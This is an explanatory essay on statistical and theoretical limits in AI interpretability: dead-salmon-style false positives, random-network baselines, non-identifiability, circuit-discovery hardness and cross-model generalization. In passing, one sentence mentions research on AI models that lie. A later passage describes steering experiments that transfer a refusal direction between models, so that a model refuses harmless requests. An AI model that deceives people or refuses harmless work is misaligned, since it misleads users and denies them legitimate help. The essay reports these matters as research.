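The other check is to apply a method to a system that can't contain what the method is meant to detect. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. It came from a fish market and was scanned an hour later, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. The researchers showed it photographs of people in social situations for ten seconds at a time, with 12 seconds of rest between them, and asked it what the people were feeling.

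The researchers then tested each voxel for a difference between the photographs and the rest periods. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one measured if the photographs had no effect. They tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold of 0.001. Sixteen passed, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity.

The explanation is the number of tests. If the photographs have no effect, each voxel still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, so the expected number of false positives is

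8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8.

If the voxels were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.999^8,064 ≈ 0.9997.

Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, and researchers usually blur the scan a little before analysing it. False positives therefore tend to come in clusters, and finding 16 is not surprising. A typical human scan has about 130,000 voxels, so the same threshold would let through about 130 false positives.

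Researchers have two main ways to correct for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below the chosen level. For the salmon, a level of 0.05 would require a p-value below about 0.000006. The other method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Researchers sort the n results from lowest to highest p-value and compare the first with 0.05/n, the second with 2 × 0.05/n, and so on. They keep every result up to the last one that passes. The table shows both corrections for five invented results.

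| p-value | No correction (limit 0.05) | False discovery rate (limit for this result) | Bonferroni (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Passes | Passes (0.01) | Passes |
| 0.012 | Passes | Passes (0.02) | Fails |
| 0.025 | Passes | Passes (0.03) | Fails |
| 0.045 | Passes | Fails (0.04) | Fails |
| 0.600 | Fails | Fails (0.05) | Fails |

No voxel in the salmon survived either type of correction, even when the researchers relaxed the level from 0.05 to 0.25.

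All the major software packages already offered these corrections. In a journal article with the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported that 347 of 490 brain-imaging articles (71 per cent) published in five journals in 2008 had used one, as had 9 of 42 posters at one conference session. Many of the researchers who didn't use one relied on a fairly strict threshold and ignored very small clusters. But simulations had shown that one such rule, a threshold of 0.005 with at least ten neighbouring voxels, would almost always produce a false positive in pure noise.

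Correction doesn't solve every problem. If researchers pick the voxels that correlate best with a personality trait and then report that correlation from the same data, the figure will be too high, because they partly selected voxels where noise happened to raise the correlation. A separate analysis by researchers at the US National Institute of Mental Health, mentioned in Scientific American's *lessons from a dead fish*, found that almost half of the brain-imaging studies published in well-known journals had unintentional biases that could distort their conclusions.

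### A BERT with random weights

In interpretability, the counterpart to the dead salmon is an untrained network. In the position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) gave 300 film reviews to a BERT with random weights, averaged its activations over each review, and found the main directions in which the averages varied. Several of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05).

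The researchers deliberately did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons, to show what a careless analysis would report, and they don't expect the correlations to survive correction. But they also trained probes on the random network's layers, and these predicted whether a review was positive better than chance, even for reviews outside their training data. The lack of correction would not explain that result.

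The probes succeeded because the random network receives the review as input, and random arithmetic rarely destroys all the information in its input. The dead salmon's brain, by contrast, received no information about the photographs. Suppose "awful" enters a layer as (1, 0) and "wonderful" as (0, 1), and random weights turn them into (0.3, −1.2) and (0.8, 0.5). The two outputs still differ, so a linear classifier can separate the words. The probe has found real information about the review, but that information was already in the input and doesn't show that the network computed it.

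### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As another control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, even if the word had appeared before.

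The researchers then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe them. To score a description, they marked tokens in a passage and asked the language model whether the feature responded to them. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. An earlier study had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

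The features themselves were not equally interesting. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "ship" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

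A feature for a single word is easy to describe, which may be why the random models scored so well. Text is sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages, and random weights largely preserve this sparsity. In simulations with artificial data, random layers sometimes seemed to increase it. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score for descriptions doesn't show that the features come from anything the model learned. They don't conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models.

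Tigges and colleagues' 95 per cent figure for neuron descriptions comes from a similar test, so it would be useful to know how a random network scores on it. Their harder test is less open to this objection because a random network has no performance to repair.

### What to compare a result with

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing every finding with what the same method finds in random networks, instead of with guessing. The researcher makes B random networks with the same architecture, applies the method to each of them and calculates

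p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, which is just below 0.05, so the test doesn't need many networks.

This experiment used three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. The place-name test used the language model Pythia-160M, and the others used BERT.

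| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | All layers much better | No layer significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech | All layers better | Only the middle layers significantly better, and by less |
| The latitude and longitude of a place | Much better | Final layers significantly better |

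The first row shows that a probe's success on this task is weak evidence that BERT inferred anything about the review. BERT may still represent whether a review is positive. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, though not enough to be significant.

In the place-name test, the random networks kept the word vectors that Pythia had learned in training, and only the layers after them were random. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates, probably because the names of neighbouring places appear in similar texts. After the last random layer, the figure fell to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, so they add some geographical information beyond what the word vectors already contain. Making the word vectors random too would have tested whether training had taught the model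 any geography at all.

A random network can also be too weak a comparison. In the connectivity study of GPT-2 Small, shuffled labels were a harder one. Méloux and colleagues list other comparisons, such as randomizing one block of layers or using a copy of the model from partway through training. They ask researchers to report which comparison they used, because each tests something different.

The test rules out explanations that would look just as good for a network that had learned nothing, but the results still need to be corrected for multiple comparisons. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 would require a p-value of at most about 0.0042 for each layer. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0099, so no layer could pass. Meeting the corrected threshold would require at least 239 random networks.

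A finding can also pass the test and still be misleading. If a probe does much better on a trained network than on an untrained one, training made the information easier to read, but the model may not use it. The test also doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well, a problem called non-identifiability.

### Reforms in brain imaging and in interpretability

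Correction for multiple comparisons became much more common in brain imaging after the salmon study, but the corrections did not always work. In 2016, Anders Eklund and colleagues analysed scans of 499 healthy people at rest as if the people had been doing a task. About 5 per cent of the analyses should have found an effect by chance. With some common settings in standard software, up to 70 per cent did, because the software's correction relied on wrong assumptions about how noise spreads between voxels.

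In a 2020 study, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and the same nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their conclusions often differed. Many psychologists responded to similar problems in their own field by using larger samples and preregistering their studies, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

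Some of these reforms should be easier to adopt in interpretability. Researchers can randomize the weights in a copy of a network at any time, but they can't scramble a person's synapses and leave the rest of the brain intact. Eklund and colleagues used resting scans as a clever substitute, though the brain is still active at rest.

Larger samples will probably help interpretability less than they help brain imaging, where studies often had too few participants because scans are expensive. Prompts cost almost nothing, and with enough of them even a tiny advantage over guessing becomes statistically significant. A random network would have the same advantage, so the choice of comparison matters more than the number of prompts.

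Preregistration is also possible. The researchers who mapped connectivity in Llama-3.1-8B fixed their hypotheses before collecting data from the model. But an experiment on an open model may take only minutes, so readers have to trust that the researchers didn't run it before registering it. Méloux and colleagues would not apply their rules to exploratory work, which is meant to find hypotheses worth testing.

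Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as limiting a probe's power or adding a random baseline, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. This is their reply to the possible objection that the field needs better methods more than better statistics. The salmon study supports making such checks routine. The corrections were already in the software in 2008, but more than a quarter of the articles that Bennett and colleagues counted did not use them.

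## Theoretical limits on what these experiments can show

A random-network control can expose a false finding, but it can't show that an explanation that passes it is the only one that fits. Several obstacles to finding a single correct explanation would remain even with perfect recordings and no statistical mistakes. Researchers have proved some of them mathematically.

### Marr's levels in interpretability

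He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate Marr's three levels with a supermarket cash register. The problem it solves is addition. Its procedure might be to add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or it could use binary numbers or even Roman numerals. The physical realization might be a set of gears or a silicon chip. Someone who only checks that the totals are right can't tell which procedure the register uses.

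In 2024, several groups proposed organizing interpretability research by these levels. He and colleagues want each study to state which level its main claim is about. For example, "this model can complete sentences grammatically" is about the problem, "it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb" is about the procedure, and "these neurons encode the subject's number" is about the realization. He and colleagues found that most research on deception by AI models had focused on finding the responsible circuits, and much less on what counts as lying for a model or which inputs lead it to lie.

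*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) divides the middle level into what a network represents and what it does with those representations. The paper compares the growth of interpretability to psychology's turn in the 1960s away from behaviourism, which had studied only stimuli and responses.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) adds a level between procedure and realization for primitives, the basic operations from which a network builds its procedures. Its main example is recalling a fact, such as the capital of France. One possible procedure raises the scores of everything associated with France and everything associated with capitals, then picks the highest total. Suppose "France" adds 3 to wine and 2 to Paris, while "capital" adds 3 to Rome and 2 to Paris.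 Paris wins with 4, even though each word adds more to another candidate.

The primitive here could be a lookup, in which one stored vector detects a pattern and another supplies the associated information. In a feed-forward neuron, the input weights wᵢ can detect the pattern and the output vector vᵢ can supply the information.

Vilas and colleagues argue that many interpretability studies find components that affect a behaviour without specifying what those components do. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood them better only after proposing the steps that speech processing requires. The levels of explanation also constrain one another, since a proposed procedure must be wrong if the network can't perform its operations. These constraints rule out some candidate procedures, though more than one may remain.

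### Several explanations for one network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the right kind would determine it uniquely. An explanation of a network is non-identifiable if incompatible alternatives fit the same evidence equally well.

Suppose a small network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its unit p is 1 if at least one input is 1, and its unit q is 1 if both are. A researcher considers two rules for how the network combines p and q.

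| Inputs | p | q | Network's output | Rule 1: "p and not q" | Rule 2: "p differs from q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 1 | Never observed | 0 | 1 |

No amount of recording can distinguish the rules, because no input produces the last row. But the researcher can intervene by running the network on two 1s and patching in the value of p from a run on two 0s. The output will then show which rule is right.

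Interventions can leave more than one candidate explanation. Earlier in 2025, Méloux and colleagues had trained small networks on logical tasks like this one and listed every candidate. They first looked for circuits that reproduced the behaviour and then interpreted them as logic gates. In one network trained on the task in the table, 85 different circuits gave the right answer for every input. Each circuit had an average of about 536 possible interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for activations that behaved like its variables under intervention. Several algorithms matched the network perfectly, and a single algorithm could match it in several places.

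Nobody can make a complete list like this for a language model, so it is unclear how many rival explanations a typical language model finding has. Some findings don't face this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the effect of a fully specified intervention is identifiable, because the researcher can measure it. But if other components could produce the same behaviour, the claim that the mechanism is located in the component with the largest effect is not identifiable.

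### When the mapping does the work

The search for activations that behave like an algorithm's variables is part of an approach called causal abstraction. Take the sentences in which one person gives something to another. A simple algorithm for completing them has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it answers with the other name. If a researcher replaces this variable with its value from a sentence with the opposite order, the algorithm's answer changes. The researcher makes the matching swap in the network and checks whether its answer changes too. The score is

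interchange intervention accuracy = share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

The variable may not correspond to particular neurons. Researchers therefore train a reversible map, φ, that re-expresses the activations h as a new list of numbers. They swap some of those numbers and convert the result back:

new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some numbers replaced).

Most researchers require φ to be linear, so in practice it does little more than rotate the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task.

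Two of the assumptions explain why: every input must produce a different pattern of activations in each layer, and each layer must have at least one pattern that leads to each possible output. Since the pattern identifies the input, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. For each swap, it can return a pattern that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, even though the map computed the answer.

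The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in experiments the problem also arose in networks that couldn't. Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm for completing sentences about giving on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a sufficiently complex map, they reached 100 per cent accuracy even in models with random weights. In the largest model, the most complex map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

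Linear maps look more trustworthy because their success roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But a linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the map may have contributed something of its own. As with probes, researchers have to choose between a restricted map, which can miss information, and a powerful one, which can supply the answer itself.

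Testing a map on new inputs helps. When Sutter and colleagues tested one on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if only one circuit fits, finding it may take too long. Each component is either in a circuit or out of it, so n components have 2ⁿ subsets. The table shows how long testing them all would take at a million subsets per second.

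| Components | Subsets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 1 second |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 13 days |
| 60 | About 1.2 million trillion | About 37,000 years |

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and the number of subsets of those has 309 digits.

A problem with many possible solutions can still be easy to solve. There are an enormous number of routes between two cities on a road map, but software finds the shortest quickly because it can rule out most of them without checking each one. The question is whether a similar shortcut exists for finding circuits.

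Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many questions about circuits are NP-hard ("hard" in the next table). Computer scientists widely believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The paper studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple networks much like the feed-forward part of a transformer.

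| What the researcher wants to find | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Easy |
| A small set of neurons that gives the network's output for one input by itself | Hard |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | Hard |
| A small set of neurons that, when patched, produces the output of another run | Hard |
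| A small set of neurons that gives the network's output for every possible input | Harder still |
| A set of any size that gives the output for one input, plus one neuron it can't do without | Easy |

Shallow networks are no easier in general. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation for the problem of finding the smallest circuit. For example, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons.

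The last row describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. One way to find one is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. With 20 neurons, this takes at most 20 tests instead of a million. The remaining set preserves the output, and removing the restored neuron would change it. But many of the other neurons may be unnecessary, and removing neurons in a different order may leave a different set.

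A popular automated method, published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, similarly removes one component at a time if the effect on behaviour is small enough. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find the smallest ones reliably. This would help explain why researchers often find circuits that contain unnecessary parts, vary with the settings of the analysis, or work on the tested inputs but fail on others.

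### What a worst-case result implies

A worst-case result rules out an efficient method guaranteed to work on every network. It doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse, because training might produce regular structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods have had mixed results.

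Some NP-hard problems are also manageable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues proved that researchers can translate several of the single-input questions into the standard problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Programs for this problem work reasonably well on many practical cases. The translation doesn't work for finding a small circuit that is right for every possible input.

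The results apply to transformers when researchers want to analyse the individual neurons in their feed-forward layers. A search among a few dozen larger components may still be feasible.

In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) imagined neuroscientists who had complete maps of a neural circuit and could observe and alter it freely. They proved that finding or approximating the relevant circuit would still be hard. But their model of a biological network was very abstract, so the proof gives little indication of how hard it would be to find a particular brain circuit.

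*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) goes further and shows that, under certain assumptions, one version of the task is undecidable, so no procedure can solve it in every case, however long it runs. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which limits what one program can determine about the behaviour of others. The paper also describes some standard systems that can be reverse engineered. If a network has a fixed size and a finite set of inputs, a researcher could in principle test everything, so the practical obstacle is time.

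### Gershman's conclusion

In The Transmitter, Gershman concludes from results like these that there are "insurmountable" barriers to explaining complex networks through their circuits. He writes that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a network fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and even an approximate understanding can be out of reach.

The number of tests needed can grow very fast as a network gets larger. Suppose a network has 20 components and a behaviour stops only when a researcher silences one particular set of ten. There are 184,756 possible sets of ten, and if no other test gives a clue, the researcher may have to try nearly all of them.

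Neuroscientists often summarise the activity of many neurons as a few main patterns. Gershman adds that in AI models, such a summary can describe behaviour well on the original data but fail on data of a different kind. He thinks all these problems should worry neuroscientists as well as interpretability researchers. He also thinks neuroscience needs more than prediction, for the reason his L-DOPA example illustrates.

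A worst-case result doesn't justify the word "insurmountable." Adolfi and colleagues, who proved some of the hardness results, write that these results should not "paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Gershman's warning is more serious for neuroscience than for AI interpretability, because an experimenter studying a brain may have time for only a few dozen interventions and can't record all of their effects.

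### Easier questions and practical standards

One response is to restrict the explanations researchers may propose, for instance to linear maps or circuits with few parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a practical reason to keep explanations small: people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. But a restriction helps only if it permits a good explanation. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, the best linear map may be wrong even if it is unique.

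Another response is to accept a less complete answer. Approximating the smallest circuit is of limited help, because the hardness proofs also cover several kinds of approximation. It works better to look for a quasi-minimal circuit, which is easy to find and gives the researcher at least one neuron whose removal is sure to break the circuit.

A third response is to judge an explanation by how well it allows people to predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a definition. Researchers first specify which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The explanation's total error is then

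L(e) = average difference between the network's true answers and the answers that explanation e gives.

The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. We can compare three candidate explanations of the earlier redundant system, in which either of two parts, A and B, can produce a behaviour.

| Parts removed | What happens | "Only A produces it" | "Only B produces it" | "Either can produce it" |
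|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| A | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| B | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Both | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Share of wrong answers | – | 25% | 25% | 0% |

If the researchers ask only about the first and last rows, all three explanations fit perfectly and the task is not identifiable. The third explanation fits best when they ask all four questions. If they considered only explanations that name a single part, the first two would fit equally well, no matter how many times they repeated the experiment.

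On this view, the correct explanation of a network depends on what people want to know. Someone who wants to predict a model's mistakes and someone who wants to edit a fact may need different explanations. But for a given task, which explanation is best is a matter of fact. If several are equally good, the paper recommends reporting them all instead of choosing one.

This standard is weak because its results depend on which questions are chosen. Two explanations that agree on every tested prompt can disagree completely on untested ones, which is where people most need an explanation. Asking a wider range of questions reduces this risk but requires more experiments, which brings back the problem of time.

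### Six principles for inferring a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu and colleagues set out principles for moving from an experimental result to a claim about mechanism, drawn from mistakes that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have both made. They number the principles from 0 because the first applies to all the others.

| Principle | The inference it blocks |
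|---|---|
| 0. Results depend on measurement | "This method shows a clear pattern, so the network computes with it" |
| 1. The unit of explanation is a hypothesis | "We found interpretable neurons, so neurons are the right parts to study" |
| 2. Information may be present but unused | "We can decode it, so the network uses it" |
| 3. Having an effect is different from having a known role | "Changing this part changes the behaviour, so we know what the part does" |
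| 4. Roles are different from organization | "We know what each part does, so we know how they work together" |
| 5. Look for what stays the same | "This explanation fits one case, so its details are essential" |

Principle 0 matters even for interventions. For example, the result of activation patching can change with how researchers alter the prompt and which score they use to measure the effect. For principle 1, Hu and colleagues suggest checking neighbouring levels. Researchers who find a selective neuron should test whether the rest of the population carries the same information, and those who find a pattern across a population should test whether a few neurons can account for it.

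Studies of unused grammatical information illustrate principle 2, and songbirds' recovery after a lesion illustrates principle 3. To establish a part's role, researchers should state the operation they think it performs, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect and what it will leave unchanged. In the experiments on mice planning a lick, silencing one side of the brain and then both revealed how the two sides depended on each other, which shows what principle 4 adds.

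Principle 5 leads back to principle 1. If sparse autoencoders find different individual features from one training run to the next, but the features together cover the same set of directions in the activations, the set may be a better unit of explanation than any one feature. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go through the principles repeatedly, in no fixed order, and a single study may address only some of them.

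These principles would catch some cases of non-identifiability. In the example with parts A and B, principle 4 calls for a series of removals, and removing each part separately rules out the two wrong explanations. The random Pythia models are a harder test because the complex maps passed the check in principle 2, which is to change the information and see whether behaviour changes as expected. Principle 0 would lead researchers to question how much the map contributed, and a search for what stays the same would have exposed the failure on new names.

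Principles 3 and 4 also require researchers to compare rival explanations, but Hu and colleagues offer no way to tell whether the list of rivals is complete. They mention that features from sparse autoencoders are not a unique description of a model's activity, but don't discuss Sutter and colleagues' theorem or the hardness of finding circuits. Testing the dependencies among many parts can require an exponential number of interventions. Researchers who follow all six principles can therefore report which explanations they have ruled out, but they would need further assumptions to claim that the remaining one is unique.

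## Carrying a result from one brain, animal or model to another

An explanation may hold only for the network that researchers studied, even when there is no competing explanation. Neuroscientists want to learn about brains in general, and drug researchers want to learn about patients they haven't studied, so both have to ask how far their results generalize. Interpretability researchers face the same question whenever they study one model and then write about "language models".

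### One model and ten thousand prompts

A brain-imaging study that shows 100 pictures to 30 people samples both pictures and people. A study that runs 10,000 prompts through GPT-2 Small samples many prompts but only one model. Adding prompts makes the estimate for GPT-2 Small more precise, but doesn't show how much other models differ from it.

If researchers test M models on n prompts each, the typical error in their estimate of the average effect across models is about

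√(b² / M + w² / (M × n)),

where b is how much the effect varies between models and w is how much it varies between prompts. Suppose the effect of an ablation varies by 10 percentage points between models and by 20 between prompts. One model and 10,000 prompts give a typical error of 10 points. Ten models and 100 prompts each give 3.2 points, with a tenth as many runs. A researcher with one model can't even calculate the first figure, because estimating b takes at least two models.

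Monkey experiments often have a milder form of this problem. Afraz and colleagues, for example, stimulated face cells in two monkeys. The second monkey makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of one individual, but two are too few to measure how much monkeys vary.

The formula also assumes a random sample of models, which nobody has. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Existing models cover only the combinations that companies and research groups had reasons to build. Psychologists have a similar problem because so many of their subjects are English speakers from Western, industrialized countries.

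Some questions require studying only one model. Every user of a particular chatbot talks to a copy with the same parameters, so a study of one copy covers every copy until the company changes the model. The study's results still have to generalize to new prompts.

### Attention heads that form on schedule

Researchers have to decide what "the same mechanism" means before asking whether two models share one. Trott suggests comparing what the components do, where they are in the model, when they form in training, how they connect to other components, and how they are arranged geometrically.

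Trott tested two of these criteria, time and place, on attention heads that attend to the previous token. The test used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each starting from different random parameters. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve over the course of training explained 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token.

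The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest head formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Claims about when these heads form therefore carry over better than claims about where they form. Trott measured only what the heads attended to, so the study doesn't show that they had the same function in every model.

### A procedure that outlives its parts

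The best-studied case is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name into the answer.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same steps in the larger GPT-2 Medium. They then gave that model a different task, in which it read a list of coloured objects and had to name the colour of one. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78 per cent) mattered for both. The heads that steer attention away from wrong names were active in the new task but gave no useful signal. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit work as it does with names, accuracy rose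 from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the name circuit over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads made up for the loss. The circuit's three steps remained important throughout, although the smallest model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used to detect repeated names. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks. Tigges and colleagues warn that these tasks are simple and that harder ones might allow more varied solutions.

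The procedure carries over less well between families. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* scored how hard it is to tell two models apart by their internal representations when they complete such sentences, with 1 meaning impossible. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Researchers can therefore learn something about a large Pythia model on this task by studying a small one, but much less about GPT-2.

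Biological circuits can also do the same job with different parts. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives a rhythm in a lobster's stomach. Hundreds of thousands produced a realistic rhythm, though their cells and connection strengths differed widely. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence on language models and advises against assuming either that a circuit will work in a new setting or that it will fail.

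### Moving a direction into another model

Researchers can test transfer directly by taking a tool from one model and using it in another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this with 11 models from five families, which make 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then found a direction for refusal in the first model, passed it through the map and added it to the second model's activations while that model answered harmless requests. They calculated

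recovery = extra refusals with the carried direction / extra refusals with the model's own direction.

A map fitted on ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 54 per cent. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests raised this to 102 per cent. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems gave 2 per cent, and random directions gave about 1 per cent. With the map that included the harmful and harmless requests, a direction carried from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one worked about as well as the larger model's own direction.

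The choice of prompts may explain why earlier results were mixed. In one 2026 study, a direction carried between model families changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. Because their 110 pairs involve only 11 models, Armstrong and colleagues based their uncertainty estimates on models instead of pairs, which made the margins of error two to three times wider.

### Features that come and go

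A sparse autoencoder adds a second source of variation, because its own training starts from random numbers. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 16,384-feature autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, differing only in their starting numbers. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. They found that 52.2 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 9.8 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent of them. With ten times the usual training, about 8 per cent of features were still unstable.

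The unstable features did not come from nowhere. Together they occupied much the same subspace, or set of directions, in every run. For example, suppose one run finds the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 2/3, so no feature in one matches a feature in the other. Either set can still describe every point in the same three-dimensional space. Retraining would therefore invalidate a claim about one feature but not a claim about the space.

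Unstable features also mattered less to the model's predictions, since removing four times as many of them did less damage than removing stable ones. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so checking stability can reveal a case where plausible descriptions of features are misleading.

The figures depend on the model and the type of autoencoder. An older type had only 0.3 per cent unstable features in GPT-2 but rebuilt the activations less accurately. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only 30 per cent of features recurred between training runs in Llama-3-8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces some of the instability to a few extremely large activations, which different runs rebuild with different features. Even a feature that recurs in 96 autoencoders for GPT-2 may be absent from another language model.

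### What happens to drugs that work in animals

Biologists study model organisms, such as mice and fruit flies, partly as substitutes for people. Because these species share ancestry with humans, biologists have reason to expect some results to carry over, but in drug development that expectation often fails.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, combined earlier reviews from many fields of medicine. About half of the therapies tested in animals went on to a study in people, and 5 per cent gained regulatory approval. Positive results in animals and people agreed 86 per cent of the time, although poorly designed early trials in people could make the agreement look better than it is. A company can abandon a drug because of its side effects or cost, so the low approval rate doesn't mean that 95 per cent of the animal results were wrong.

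*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for sudden injuries, started from 1,257 studies in small rodents, one fifth of which led to trials in people. There was enough information to tell what happened next for 83 drugs.

| Outcome | Drugs |
|---|---|
| New drug approved for the use tested in rodents | 3 |
| Approved for that use, with caveats | 4 |
| Approved only in some regions | 5 |
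| Approved for a different use | 29 |
| Failed | 15 |
| Not approved | 27 |

The success rate depends heavily on whether it counts all promising treatments or only those that reach clinical trials. An older review, *Animal to human translation*, cites a study of 101 articles about promising new treatments, of which 16 reached clinical trials and 12 had a positive result there. *The 5% Problem*, which examines responses to Ineichen and colleagues' 5 per cent figure, found no consensus. Some researchers consider animals indispensable in certain fields, while others think the figure shows that the approach is exhausted.

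### Model organisms made of software

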